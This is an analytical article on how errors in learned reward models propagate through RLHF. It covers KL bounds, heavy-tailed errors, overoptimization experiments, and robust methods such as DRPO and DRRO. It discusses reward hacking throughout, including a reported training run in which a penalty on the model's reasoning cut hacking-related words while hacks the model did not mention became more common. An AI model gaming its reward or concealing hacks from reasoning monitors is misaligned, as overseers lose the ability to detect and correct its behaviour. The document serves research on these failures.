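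The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about the reward. If the reward is correct, resetting the reference policy compounds its effect, as intended, and is a safe way to reach the best response. But resets also compound the error if the reward model overrates some response. This can happen even though each step satisfies its KL penalty, because after a reset the penalty no longer measures distance from the policy whose responses people labelled.

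## When the reward model is wrong

The coverage bounds multiply the reward model's error on the training responses by a factor that measures how far the policy has moved. They assume that this error is small and that it shrinks with more data. Whether it shrinks depends on assumptions about the reward itself, which can be only partly checked against the training data.

### What the theorems assume about the reward

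Most of the theorems assume Bradley–Terry preferences. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, list evidence that real choices violate this assumption, for example because they depend on context. A mixed population violates it even if each person's choices satisfy it. Suppose half the users score three answers 6, 3 and 0, while the other half have no opinion and choose at random. The best answer then beats the middle one 73% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst equally often. Given those two rates, Bradley–Terry predicts that the best answer beats the worst 88% of the time, but the real rate is 75%. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons predicts 67% for each of the first two and about 80% for the third, and more data from the same users won't change that.

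The theorems also assume that the true reward is one of the functions the reward model can represent. If it isn't, the reward model's error stops falling at some floor, however many pairs the developer collects. With a floor of 0.02 and a coverage coefficient of 10,000, the upper bound on the trained policy's average error never drops below 2.

The guarantees also require a limit on the size of individual errors. Huang et al. and Liu et al. assume that rewards lie in a known range. Other results require only that the error be light-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows.

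### What accuracy on held-out pairs measures

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the accuracy, but it has the same effect on the trained policy as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Developers could detect the wrong scale by measuring the likelihood that the reward model assigns to the held-out labels. But neither measure detects errors on responses that are missing from the held-out pairs, and training may favour those responses.

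The link between accuracy and the resulting policy is weak in practice too. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weak positive correlation in a synthetic setting, where reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that PPO gave about the same results with every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. So above a modest benchmark score, matching the reward model to the policy mattered more than the score itself.

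One improvement is to measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports accuracy on responses sampled from the initial policy and, separately, on responses from UltraFeedback. Even the first figure only covers responses from the policy before training.

The held-out prompts can also fail to reveal a reward model's mistake. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a harmlessness reward model that rewards refusals of harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, which wasn't used in training, penalizes the same refusals. The problem doesn't arise on a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing is correct. A reward model that favored refusals regardless of the prompt would therefore look accurate on harmful prompts, and training with it would teach the language model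 to refuse habitually.

### Low training error and high regret

A reward model can have a small average error on the reference policy's responses and still be badly wrong about one of them. Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of one in a million. The reward model scores that response 10, but its true reward is 0, and every other response is correctly scored 0. The average error on the reference policy's responses is then $10^{-6}\times10=10^{-5}$. A held-out set of 10,000 pairs has about a 2% chance of containing the misscored response.

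Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the response's probability by $e^{10/\beta}$ and rescales. At $\beta=1$ it gives the response 2.2%. At $\beta=0.5$ it gives it 99.8%:

$$\frac{10^{-6}e^{20}}{10^{-6}e^{20}+(1-10^{-6})}\approx\frac{485}{486}.$$

The rare response's probability under the trained policy reaches one half at $\beta\approx0.72$. Training raises the average error from 0.00001 to 0.22 at $\beta=1$ and to 9.98 at $\beta=0.5$. This error causes no regret here, because every response has the same true reward. But if the rare response had a true reward of $-10$ and still scored 10, training would produce the same policies, and the regret would be 0.22 and 9.98, even though the average error before training would be only $2\times10^{-5}$.

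Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call this gap an error–regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They fix an error level and a limit on regret, and call a data distribution safe if every learned reward with an average error below that level leads to a policy with regret below the limit. They prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret. For a single prompt, suppose every response has probability at least $m$ in the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$. The errors on the best response and the chosen one then add up to at most $\varepsilon/m$, so the regret is at most $\varepsilon/m$.

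The problem is that $m$ can be very small. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, the average error must be below $10^{-7}$ to keep regret below 0.1. A 100-token response in which each token has probability one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the average error would have to be below $10^{-31}$, which no preference dataset could achieve.

They also prove that for any fixed error level, however low, some realistic data distributions aren't safe. In the one-prompt version, suppose the worst response has probability $\varepsilon$ and the learned reward overrates it by slightly more than 1, the full range of rewards. The average error is then about $\varepsilon$, but a policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives the worst response.

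They show that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. In the example, if all other responses score 0, a score of $\beta\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ is enough to raise a response's probability from $p$ to one half. At $\beta=0.1$, that score is 1.4 for a one-in-a-million response and 2.8 for a one-in-a-trillion response. The problems persist because the required score grows only with the logarithm of rarity, while the response's contribution to the average error shrinks in proportion to $p$.

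Bounding scores between 0 and 1 helps by keeping the probability of the one-in-a-million response at or below 2.2% when $\beta=0.1$. But $p$ can also be the total probability of many bad responses that share a feature the reward model overrates. If that total starts at one in 10,000, it could still reach 69%.

Chance alone can cause errors like these, even when the reward model is well built. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove this in *Sail into the Headwind*, using examples with three responses, rewards between 0 and 1, and labels that follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The data distribution covers the best response well, giving it more than half of the probability. Still, for any number of pairs, there are examples in which DPO's reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy with a probability of at least $\frac{1}{e(1+e)}$, or about 10%.

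That figure follows if a poor response appears in one pair out of $N$ on average. The chance that it appears exactly once is then at least $1/e$. If its reward is 1 lower than its rival's, the label still favours it with probability $\frac{1}{1+e}$, or 27%. DPO treats this single label as reliable. The policies in these examples can give no response more than 58% of the probability, so with a uniform reference the KL divergence never exceeds about 0.12. A small divergence therefore didn't prevent the loss. χPO fails in the same way for $\beta$ up to 1/3. This doesn't contradict its guarantee, because Rashidinejad and Tian let the training responses come from a source other than the reference policy.

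### A bound from the KL divergence

The KL divergence does limit the damage if the reward error is well behaved. Write $e$ for the learned reward minus the true one. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, applied to $e$, gives for every $\lambda>0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\;\le\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda e}\big]\Big).$$

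The inequality follows from the same rearrangement that gave the best policy under a KL penalty, with $e$ in place of the reward and $1/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The gap between the two sides is $\frac1\lambda\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_e)$, where $\pi_e$ reweights the reference policy by $e^{\lambda e}$. A KL divergence is never negative, so neither is the gap.

In the one-in-a-million example at $\beta=0.5$, the inequality holds with equality at $\lambda=2$. The KL divergence is 13.8, the second term in the brackets is 6.2, and half their sum is the true average error of 10. But a developer could not have obtained the 6.2. A sample of 100,000 responses from the reference policy has a 90% chance of missing the overrated one. If the sample misses it, the estimate of the second term is zero for every $\lambda$, and the developer can make the estimated bound arbitrarily small by choosing a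 large $\lambda$.

So we have to make an assumption about the tail of the error to get the second term. The table shows the best bound over all $\lambda$ for errors with mean zero under the reference policy. The normal and exponential errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Assumption about the error | KL = 1 | KL = 10 | KL = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.14 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Exponential upper tail | 0.21 | 1.26 | 5.4 |
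| Only that it lies between −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy upper tail | infinite | infinite | infinite |

On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the bound at a KL divergence of 10 is informative if the error is normal but vacuous if it has an exponential tail. The two errors have the same mean and standard deviation, the statistics a developer is most likely to check. Knowing only that errors can't exceed 1 gives no informative bound at any of these divergences.

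The bound also explains why one KL budget can't suit every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters without a penalty for diverging from the reference model. At similar KL divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model showed severe overoptimization, while the other two didn't immediately collapse.

### Heavy tails and light tails

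The infinite entries in the table reflect a real failure, not just a weakness of the inequality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reward has a heavy upper tail under the reference policy (one that falls more slowly than every exponential), some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. When the error causes the heavy tail and true quality has a light one, these policies are essentially no better than the reference.

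Their construction takes the responses with an error above some threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$, which raises the average error by about $c$ or more. Suppose that errors above $t$ have a probability of $1/t^3$. With $t=10{,}000$ and $c=10$, the policy raises the probability of such an error from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-3}$, for a KL divergence of only 0.02. With $t$ at a million, the divergence is 0.0003 and the average error still rises by about 10 or more. Nearly all of the policy's responses are the same as before, so users would hardly notice the change. If errors above $t$ had a probability of $e^{-t}$ instead, the same rise in average error would require a divergence of about 10.

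The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues themselves think that reward and divergence are more likely to grow together under a fixed KL penalty, which might still improve true quality.

They also state that if error and true value are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average true value grow without bound. The proof in their appendix assumes this conclusion in one of its steps, but independence gives a direct argument whenever the best policy exists. That policy reweights outputs by $e^{(\text{value}+\text{error})/\beta}$, which is a product of one factor for the value and one for the error. It therefore favours high true value exactly as it would if the reward model made no errors.

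That argument depends mostly on the error being independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues mention an example in which true value is normal with standard deviation 1, and the reward model is wrong only about ordinary responses, those with a true value between −1 and 1. For these, the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. All tails are light, and the reward model is unbiased at every true value. Without errors, a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$ would give an average true value of 10. With them, the average is 0.89, because almost all the highest scores now belong to overrated ordinary responses.

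Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the reward distributions for two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short texts generated by Llama-7B-chat were approximately normal. A smaller Pythia-based reward model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were also approximately normal, but Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

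These measurements make it unlikely that heavy tails are already visible among ordinary responses, but they show little beyond that, for three reasons. First, a sample of 16,000 has only a 1.6% chance of including a one-in-a-million response. Second, the scores measure reward rather than error, since nobody knows the true values of the texts, although Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for a light-tailed reward to hide a heavy-tailed error. Third, light tails guarantee a good result only when independence also holds, and they say it seems not to hold in practice.

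### Over-optimization in experiments

The standard experiment measures the error by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels preference pairs, a smaller proxy learns from these labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. For best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the gold reward followed the curve $d(a-bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value of zero at $d=a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value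 at the peak.

If the reward model's error were independent of true value, the best policy under a KL penalty would never lose true value as the penalty weakened. Because true value did fall, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models depend on true value, so that training for a high error also activates features people dislike. They don't rule out that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

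Later work finds the pattern in other methods. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it is consistent across alignment methods and model sizes, and it can begin during the first pass through the training data. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) report peak gold rewards of 1.20 for PPO, 1.27 for GRPO (a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt), and 0.79 for standard worst-case training over reward functions.

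How much would more preference data help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation $s$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the allowed KL divergence and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

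$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ comes from applying the Donsker–Varadhan bound to the true reward instead of the error. The part with $M$ holds because the policy can at most match the best of the relevant responses in the comparisons, and there are at most about $2pM$ of those. For $p=0.001$, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 30 million raises this part of the ceiling only from $3.6s$ to $4.7s$.

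This model is pessimistic in treating responses as independent, so that a comparison gives no information about any other response, whereas a real reward model generalizes. It is optimistic in assuming that the proxy is the best estimate of the true reward given the data, which makes the proxy's average equal the true average under every policy. A larger KL budget can't lower the true reward of the policy that maximizes such a proxy, so the theory explains a plateau but not the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

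Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The highest gold reward grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is not statistically worse, and it fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer with the larger proxies. Both logarithmic formulas imply steeply diminishing returns.

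They found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer working with human preferences can't do. They also selected or reweighted responses from the fixed pools of 8,192 instead of training policies, so a response with a probability of one in a million would rarely have been in a pool where it could come to dominate.

### When one of two models is right

Xu, Ye and colleagues try to make the guarantee depend less on the reward. Their method, DRPO (doubly robust preference optimization), estimates how often people would prefer a policy's responses to the reference policy's. It uses a preference model $\hat g(y_1,y_2)$, which predicts the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and an estimate $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of the policy that wrote the training responses. With $Z=1$ if the label favours $y_1$, $Z=0$ otherwise, and $w=\pi/\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the estimate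 for a single prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\text{data}}\big[\hat g(y,y')\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\big(w(y_1)-w(y_2)\big)\big(Z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big].$$

The first part is the preference model's prediction, and the rest corrects it with the real labels. If the preference model is right, the differences $Z-\hat g$ average to zero, so the correction does too, whatever the weights are. If the reference policy is right, the weights make the correction equal to the prediction's error.

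Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, people prefer B to A 80% of the time, and the new policy always answers B. People would then prefer the new policy's answer to the reference's 77% of the time, counting ties as half. A preference model that always predicts 50% is off by 27 points, and with the right reference policy the correction adds back those 27 points. If the developer wrongly believes that the reference gives B 20% of the time, the weights are half as large and the correction is only 13.5 points, so the estimate is 63.5%. With a correct preference model, the estimate would be 77% under either belief.

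In the theorem, the bound on DRPO's shortfall contains the product of the reward model's error and the reference policy's error. The bound for PPO contains only the reward model's error, and the one for DPO only the reference policy's. If both errors are 0.1, their product is 0.01. The version for general preferences doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model.

A developer who samples the training responses from the model itself knows the reference policy exactly, which satisfies one of the two conditions. That condition would fail for the pairs in OLMo 3's data whose responses come from two different models, because the theory assumes both responses come from the same policy.

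The theorem also requires the density ratio $w$ to stay below a constant for every policy that training might choose, and the order-of-magnitude notation omits this constant. In the one-in-a-million example at $\beta=0.5$, $w$ is about a million for the overrated response. A dataset of 100,000 pairs has an 82% chance of not containing that response, in which case the correction is close to zero and the estimate depends only on the incorrect preference model. In practice, the method also clips large ratios to keep training stable, which weakens the correction where the policy has moved furthest.

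The most direct test uses film reviews, for which the true preferences and the true reference policy are known. The policy being evaluated wins 68.1% of comparisons with the reference. The estimation error became small as the sample grew when only one input was wrong, either a random preference model or an untuned base model used as the reference. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and hardly improved beyond 800 pairs. These results confirm the theory for a fixed policy, but the test didn't include a policy trained to exploit the estimate. A random preference model is also easier to correct than one with a consistent bias.

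The evidence for trained policies is indirect. With GPT-4o as the judge, DRPO's TL;DR summaries beat Dr. DPO's 72.5% of the time and those of ORPO, another relative of DPO, 57.5% of the time. Xu, Ye and colleagues attribute the weakness of DPO and its variants partly to a misspecified reference policy, but they don't test this by varying the reference. On a dialogue dataset, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model performed about as well as DPO.

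### A penalty that changed only the words

In all these methods, a learned or designed signal stands in for what the developer wants. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

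During training, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while hacks the model mentioned fell by only a tenth. A bound on hacking talk would have held throughout the run and become tighter, even though the hacking it was meant to limit got worse.

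The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the hacking-related words stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline. That comparison covers only the words, so the increase in hacking itself may have had another cause.

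## Ambiguity sets around the reward model

A developer who doubts the learned reward can train the model to do well even under the worst plausible reward function. The ambiguity sets in this section contain reward functions near the learned one, rather than the shifted versions of the preference data that Xu and colleagues use. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) treats these two kinds of uncertainty separately because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when the data are clean.

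### From a population of users to a list of scores

Wang and colleagues consider a population of users, each with their own reward function. Their nominal distribution puts all its probability on the learned reward model. For a prompt with $n$ possible responses, a reward function is a list of $n$ numbers, and the distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around the nominal distribution, whose radius $b$ they call the budget.

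This set looks complicated, but a policy's average reward depends only on the population's mean score for each response. Let $R$ be a random user's list, $s$ the mean list and $\hat r$ the learned one. Averaging can't increase the distance, so

$$\|s-\hat r\|_1=\|\mathbb{E}[R-\hat r]\|_1\le\mathbb{E}\|R-\hat r\|_1\le b .$$

Conversely, if a list $s$ is within $b$ of $\hat r$, the population in which every user has the list $s$ lies in the ball and has mean $s$. The Wasserstein ball therefore reduces to the set of mean lists $s$ with $\sum_i|s_i-\hat r_i|\le b$.

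The reduction makes the problem solvable, but it also removes all disagreement between users. Suppose the reward model scores an answer 0.5, while half the users value it at 1 and the other half at 0. The score equals the users' mean value, so the guarantee holds for this population even with a budget of zero. However, it covers only the mean and doesn't protect the half who value the answer at 0.

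### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Standard DRO chooses the policy with the highest average reward under the worst list in the set. The most damaging use of the budget is to take all of it off the response that the policy gives most often, so DRO maximizes

$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-b\max_i\pi_i .$$

Wang and colleagues propose distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO) instead. It minimizes the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap to the best policy under the same list. Suppose response $i$ turns out to be the best. Raising its score by $b$ raises the regret by $b(1-\pi_i)$, because the policy already gives that response with probability $\pi_i$. No other use of the budget does more damage, so the worst-case regret is

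$$\max_i\big[\hat r_i+b(1-\pi_i)\big]-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j .$$

To minimize this, we fix a threshold $t$ and require $\hat r_i-b\pi_i\le t$ for every response. Each response that scores above $t$ then needs a probability of at least $(\hat r_i-t)/b$, and the others need none. Any leftover probability goes to the top-scoring response. Lowering $t$ reduces the worst case but moves probability to lower-scoring responses. It helps overall as long as the gaps between the top score and the scores above $t$ add up to less than $b$, but $t$ can go no lower once the required probabilities add up to one. This is called a water-filling solution because the threshold acts like a water level.

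Suppose three responses score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.4. The first two score above the threshold $t$, so $(1.0-t)+(0.9-t)=0.4$, which gives $t=0.75$. Their probabilities are $0.25/0.4=0.625$ and $0.15/0.4=0.375$. The table compares this policy with DRO and with always giving the top response.

| Budget | Policy | Probabilities | Average learned score | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
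|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Top response | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | DRO | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | DRRO | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Top response | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.90 |
| 2 | DRO | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| 2 | DRRO | 0.48, 0.43, 0.08 | 0.89 | −0.08 | 1.14 |

At budget 2, DRO gives the response scored 0.2 as often as the one scored 1.0. It has the best worst-case value of the three policies, but only because it ignores the ranking. If the learned scores are right, its value is 0.19 lower than DRRO's and 0.30 lower than that of the policy with no robustness. Neither method offers a useful guarantee at this budget if rewards lie between 0 and 1. DRO guarantees a value of at least 0.03, which is barely above the minimum, and DRRO guarantees a regret of at most 1.14, although regret cannot exceed 1 anyway.

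The norm also affects how cautious DRO is. Suppose the set instead limits the error on each response to $\varepsilon$. Every policy then loses exactly $\varepsilon$ in the worst case, so DRO always gives the top response, as if there were no uncertainty. Wang and colleagues show that DRRO with this set chooses the same policy as DRRO with a total budget of $2\varepsilon$. With an error limit of 0.2 per response, DRRO therefore gives the same 0.625 and 0.375 as before.

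### When regret is the better target

The case for regret predates its use on language models. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, illustrate it with a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1, sells them at 2, and must order before knowing demand. Demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the Wasserstein ball has radius 10.

| Method | Papers ordered | Worst-case profit | Worst-case regret |
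|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimization | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| DRRO | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

DRO orders fewer newspapers in case demand is low, although unsold ones cost almost nothing. Compared with ordinary optimization, it raises worst-case profit by 0.21 but also raises worst-case regret by 2.75. DRO can also go wrong when some situations are bad for every policy, because the worst case may be one where no choice helps. According to *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026), Agarwal and Zhang showed in 2022 that such differences between situations can give DRO a larger regret.

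Fiechtner and Blanchet also find that DRRO changes nothing for strictly convex quadratic losses with a Wasserstein distance of order two or higher, because the ordinary solution already has the lowest worst-case regret at every radius. In other problems, even computing the worst-case regret of a given decision is NP-hard. The formula for language models avoids this difficulty because it treats each complete response as one choice and handles each prompt separately, as if the policy could set every probability freely.

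Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO's true reward is at least as high as DRO's whenever the learned scores rank the responses correctly. This is a strong condition, because if the ranking is right, the top-scoring response really is the best, and always giving it beats both methods. The theorem therefore shows that DRRO loses no more reward than DRO when robustness is unnecessary, but it can't explain why DRRO would beat training without robustness. When the ranking is wrong, DRO can do better than DRRO. In the example with budget 0.4, if the top response's true reward is 0.6, DRO's policy gets a true reward of 0.75 and DRRO's gets 0.71.

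Wang and colleagues' second comparison is based on coverage and uses a set that weights each response's error by its probability in the training data. The bound on DRO's regret then depends on how well the data cover the best policy. DRRO's bound depends on the largest difference, relative to the data, between the best policy and any policy that would be optimal under some reward in the set. DRRO's bound can be tighter because the probability that both policies give to the same responses cancels in this difference.

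DRRO's bound on regret can also be far looser than DRO's. If a response has a probability of 0.1% in the data and the weighted error is at most 0.02, the set contains rewards that raise the response's score by as much as 20. If training can go as far as a KL divergence of 0.4, it can reach some policies that give the response a probability of about 10%, and the reward with the largest increase makes such a policy optimal. When the best policy's largest density ratio is 2, the bound on regret is 0.08 for DRO and about 3.9 for DRRO. DRRO's guarantee loses the main advantage of pessimism, which is that only the comparison policy needs good coverage.

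### The benchmark

Wang and colleagues train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on prompts from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The proxy is a reward model with 184 million parameters, and a separate, larger reward model provides the gold reward. The proxy learned from 20,000 pairs labelled by the gold model and matches the gold model's labels on 85.7% of held-out pairs. Training runs for 300 steps with no KL penalty, and each step samples 16 responses per prompt, with at most 128 tokens per response. The table shows the highest gold reward reached during training, measured as the gain over the initial model and averaged over five runs.

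| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, softened, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| DRRO, exact maximum | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

DRO's peak is 0.41 below plain PPO's. A model with a valid worst-case guarantee can therefore perform worse, because training for an unlikely worst case reduces reward in the case that actually occurs.

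An ensemble, here of five reward models, is a simpler kind of reward set. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the models' scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. The lowest score is a valid lower bound on a response's true reward only if at least one model doesn't overrate the response. Five models trained on the same pairs may well share a mistake, and then there is no disagreement to trigger a penalty.

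DRRO's lead over GRPO is harder to interpret. The version closest to the theorem, which uses the exact maximum, scored lower than GRPO. The version that beat GRPO came from a search over five growth rates for the budget and four amounts of softening, and Wang and colleagues describe no comparable search for GRPO or PPO. They also tuned the settings using the gold model, so it influenced the method's design even though it was held out from the policy updates.

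The advantage also depended on the proxy. When a larger proxy agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, the curves for all methods were close together. This fits the theory, since there is little error to hedge against when the proxy's ranking is nearly correct.

### From the theorem to the code

The water-filling solution needs a list of every possible response, but training uses only groups of 16 sampled responses. The code therefore keeps GRPO and adds a bonus to the learned scores. In the exact version, the whole bonus goes to the sampled response with the highest $\hat r_i-b\pi_i$. With the default budget of 40, the bonus is so large that the learned scores have almost no effect. GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group, so the chosen response gets about 3.9 and the other 15 get about −0.26. A one-point difference between two of those 15 shrinks to 0.1.

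The softened version replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation with temperature $\tau$. The proof allows a gap of up to $\tau\log n$ between the two objectives, where $n$ is the number of possible sequences. With 100,000 tokens and 128 positions, $\log n$ is about 1,470. At the benchmark's setting of $\tau=2$, the bound is therefore about 2,900, while the learned rewards rose by less than 3.

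The code also rescales the budget. The probability of a complete response is far too small to compute with, so the code divides each one by the total for its group, and it multiplies the theoretical budget by $16/n$ to match. Read backwards, a budget of 40 in the code means $b=2.5n$ in the theorem. Now suppose the average string of tokens scores less than 2.5 points above the worst one. The theorem's policy then gives each string the probability

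$$\pi_i=\frac1n\Big(1+\frac{\hat r_i-\bar r}{2.5}\Big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score over all strings. A string that scores 5 points above average is only three times as likely as an average string. Since almost all strings are gibberish, this policy would write gibberish. The trained model doesn't, so it isn't close to the policy that the theorem describes.

It is even unclear how much the softened bonus affects training. Let $p_k$ be the probability of response $k$ divided by the group total, and $\tilde b$ the rescaled budget. The published formula for the bonus is

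$$16\,\tilde b\;\frac{e^{(\hat r_k-\tilde b p_k)/\tau}}{\sum_l \frac{1}{p_l}\,e^{(\hat r_l-\tilde b p_l)/\tau}} .$$

A single very unlikely response makes the denominator large enough to shrink every response's bonus. In the best-performing version, the budget is ten times the KL divergence, which is about 325 at the peak. If one of the 16 responses is a million times less likely than the most likely one, and the scores in the group span at most 4 points, no bonus exceeds 0.04. Over 128 tokens, an average difference in probability of only 11% per token produces a factor of a million, so such groups should be common. In those groups the method is almost the same as GRPO. The published results don't include the size of the bonuses, which would show how much of the gain the bonuses can explain.

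### What the budget has to cover

The guarantee applies only if the true mean reward is in the set. For the set used here, the errors on all possible responses to a prompt must add up to at most $b$, for every prompt. If the reward model is off by 0.01 on each of 1,000 responses to a prompt, $b$ must be at least 10. With scores between 0 and 1, every policy then has a worst-case regret of nearly 9 or more, so the guarantee is vacuous. A set that instead limited the error on each response would need a limit of only 0.01 here, but a single badly overrated response would violate it, even if nobody had sampled that response.

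Wang and colleagues choose a starting budget by comparing the proxy with the gold model on a small sample of the initial policy's responses. This measures the error only on responses the initial policy tends to produce. They then let the budget grow with the KL divergence, citing the Donsker–Varadhan bound. But that bound limits the average error on the policy's own responses, while the set limits the sum over all responses. The learned reward and the true one are both fixed during training, so the distance between them can't grow as the policy changes. If the true reward is outside the set at the start and inside it later, the starting budget was too small.

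A different set avoids the sum over responses. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, include every reward function that has a correlation of $c$ with the proxy on the reference policy's outputs. Let $g$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations under the reference policy. Measured the same way, the gain in true reward is at least

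$$c\,g-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-g^2}.$$

This is positive only if the chi-squared divergence is below $g^2/(1-c^2)$. For $c=0.4$ and a proxy gain of two standard deviations, the limit is 4.8. In the earlier example of 1,000 slightly biased choices between synonyms, the divergence is about 21,000, so the theorem would guarantee an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeded 130 standard deviations.

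Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $c$. They try several values and keep the one whose policy has the best worst-case return. For their language-model test, this is $c = 0.4$. They calculate that return assuming $c$ is right, so a good result is not evidence that it is. The theorem also requires that the policy never produce anything the reference policy can't. Some trained policies violated this requirement, and the reported worst-case returns leave those cases out.

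### Sets with a proof that they contain the truth

A stronger approach derives the set from the preference data and proves that it contains the true reward with high probability. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses all reward functions that make the observed labels nearly as probable as the best-fitting one does. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024) objects that such proofs assume that people follow a given preference model and that the true reward lies in a bounded class, and that these assumptions can easily fail in practice. It also constructs a case in which pessimistic training of this kind picks the wrong policy with high probability.

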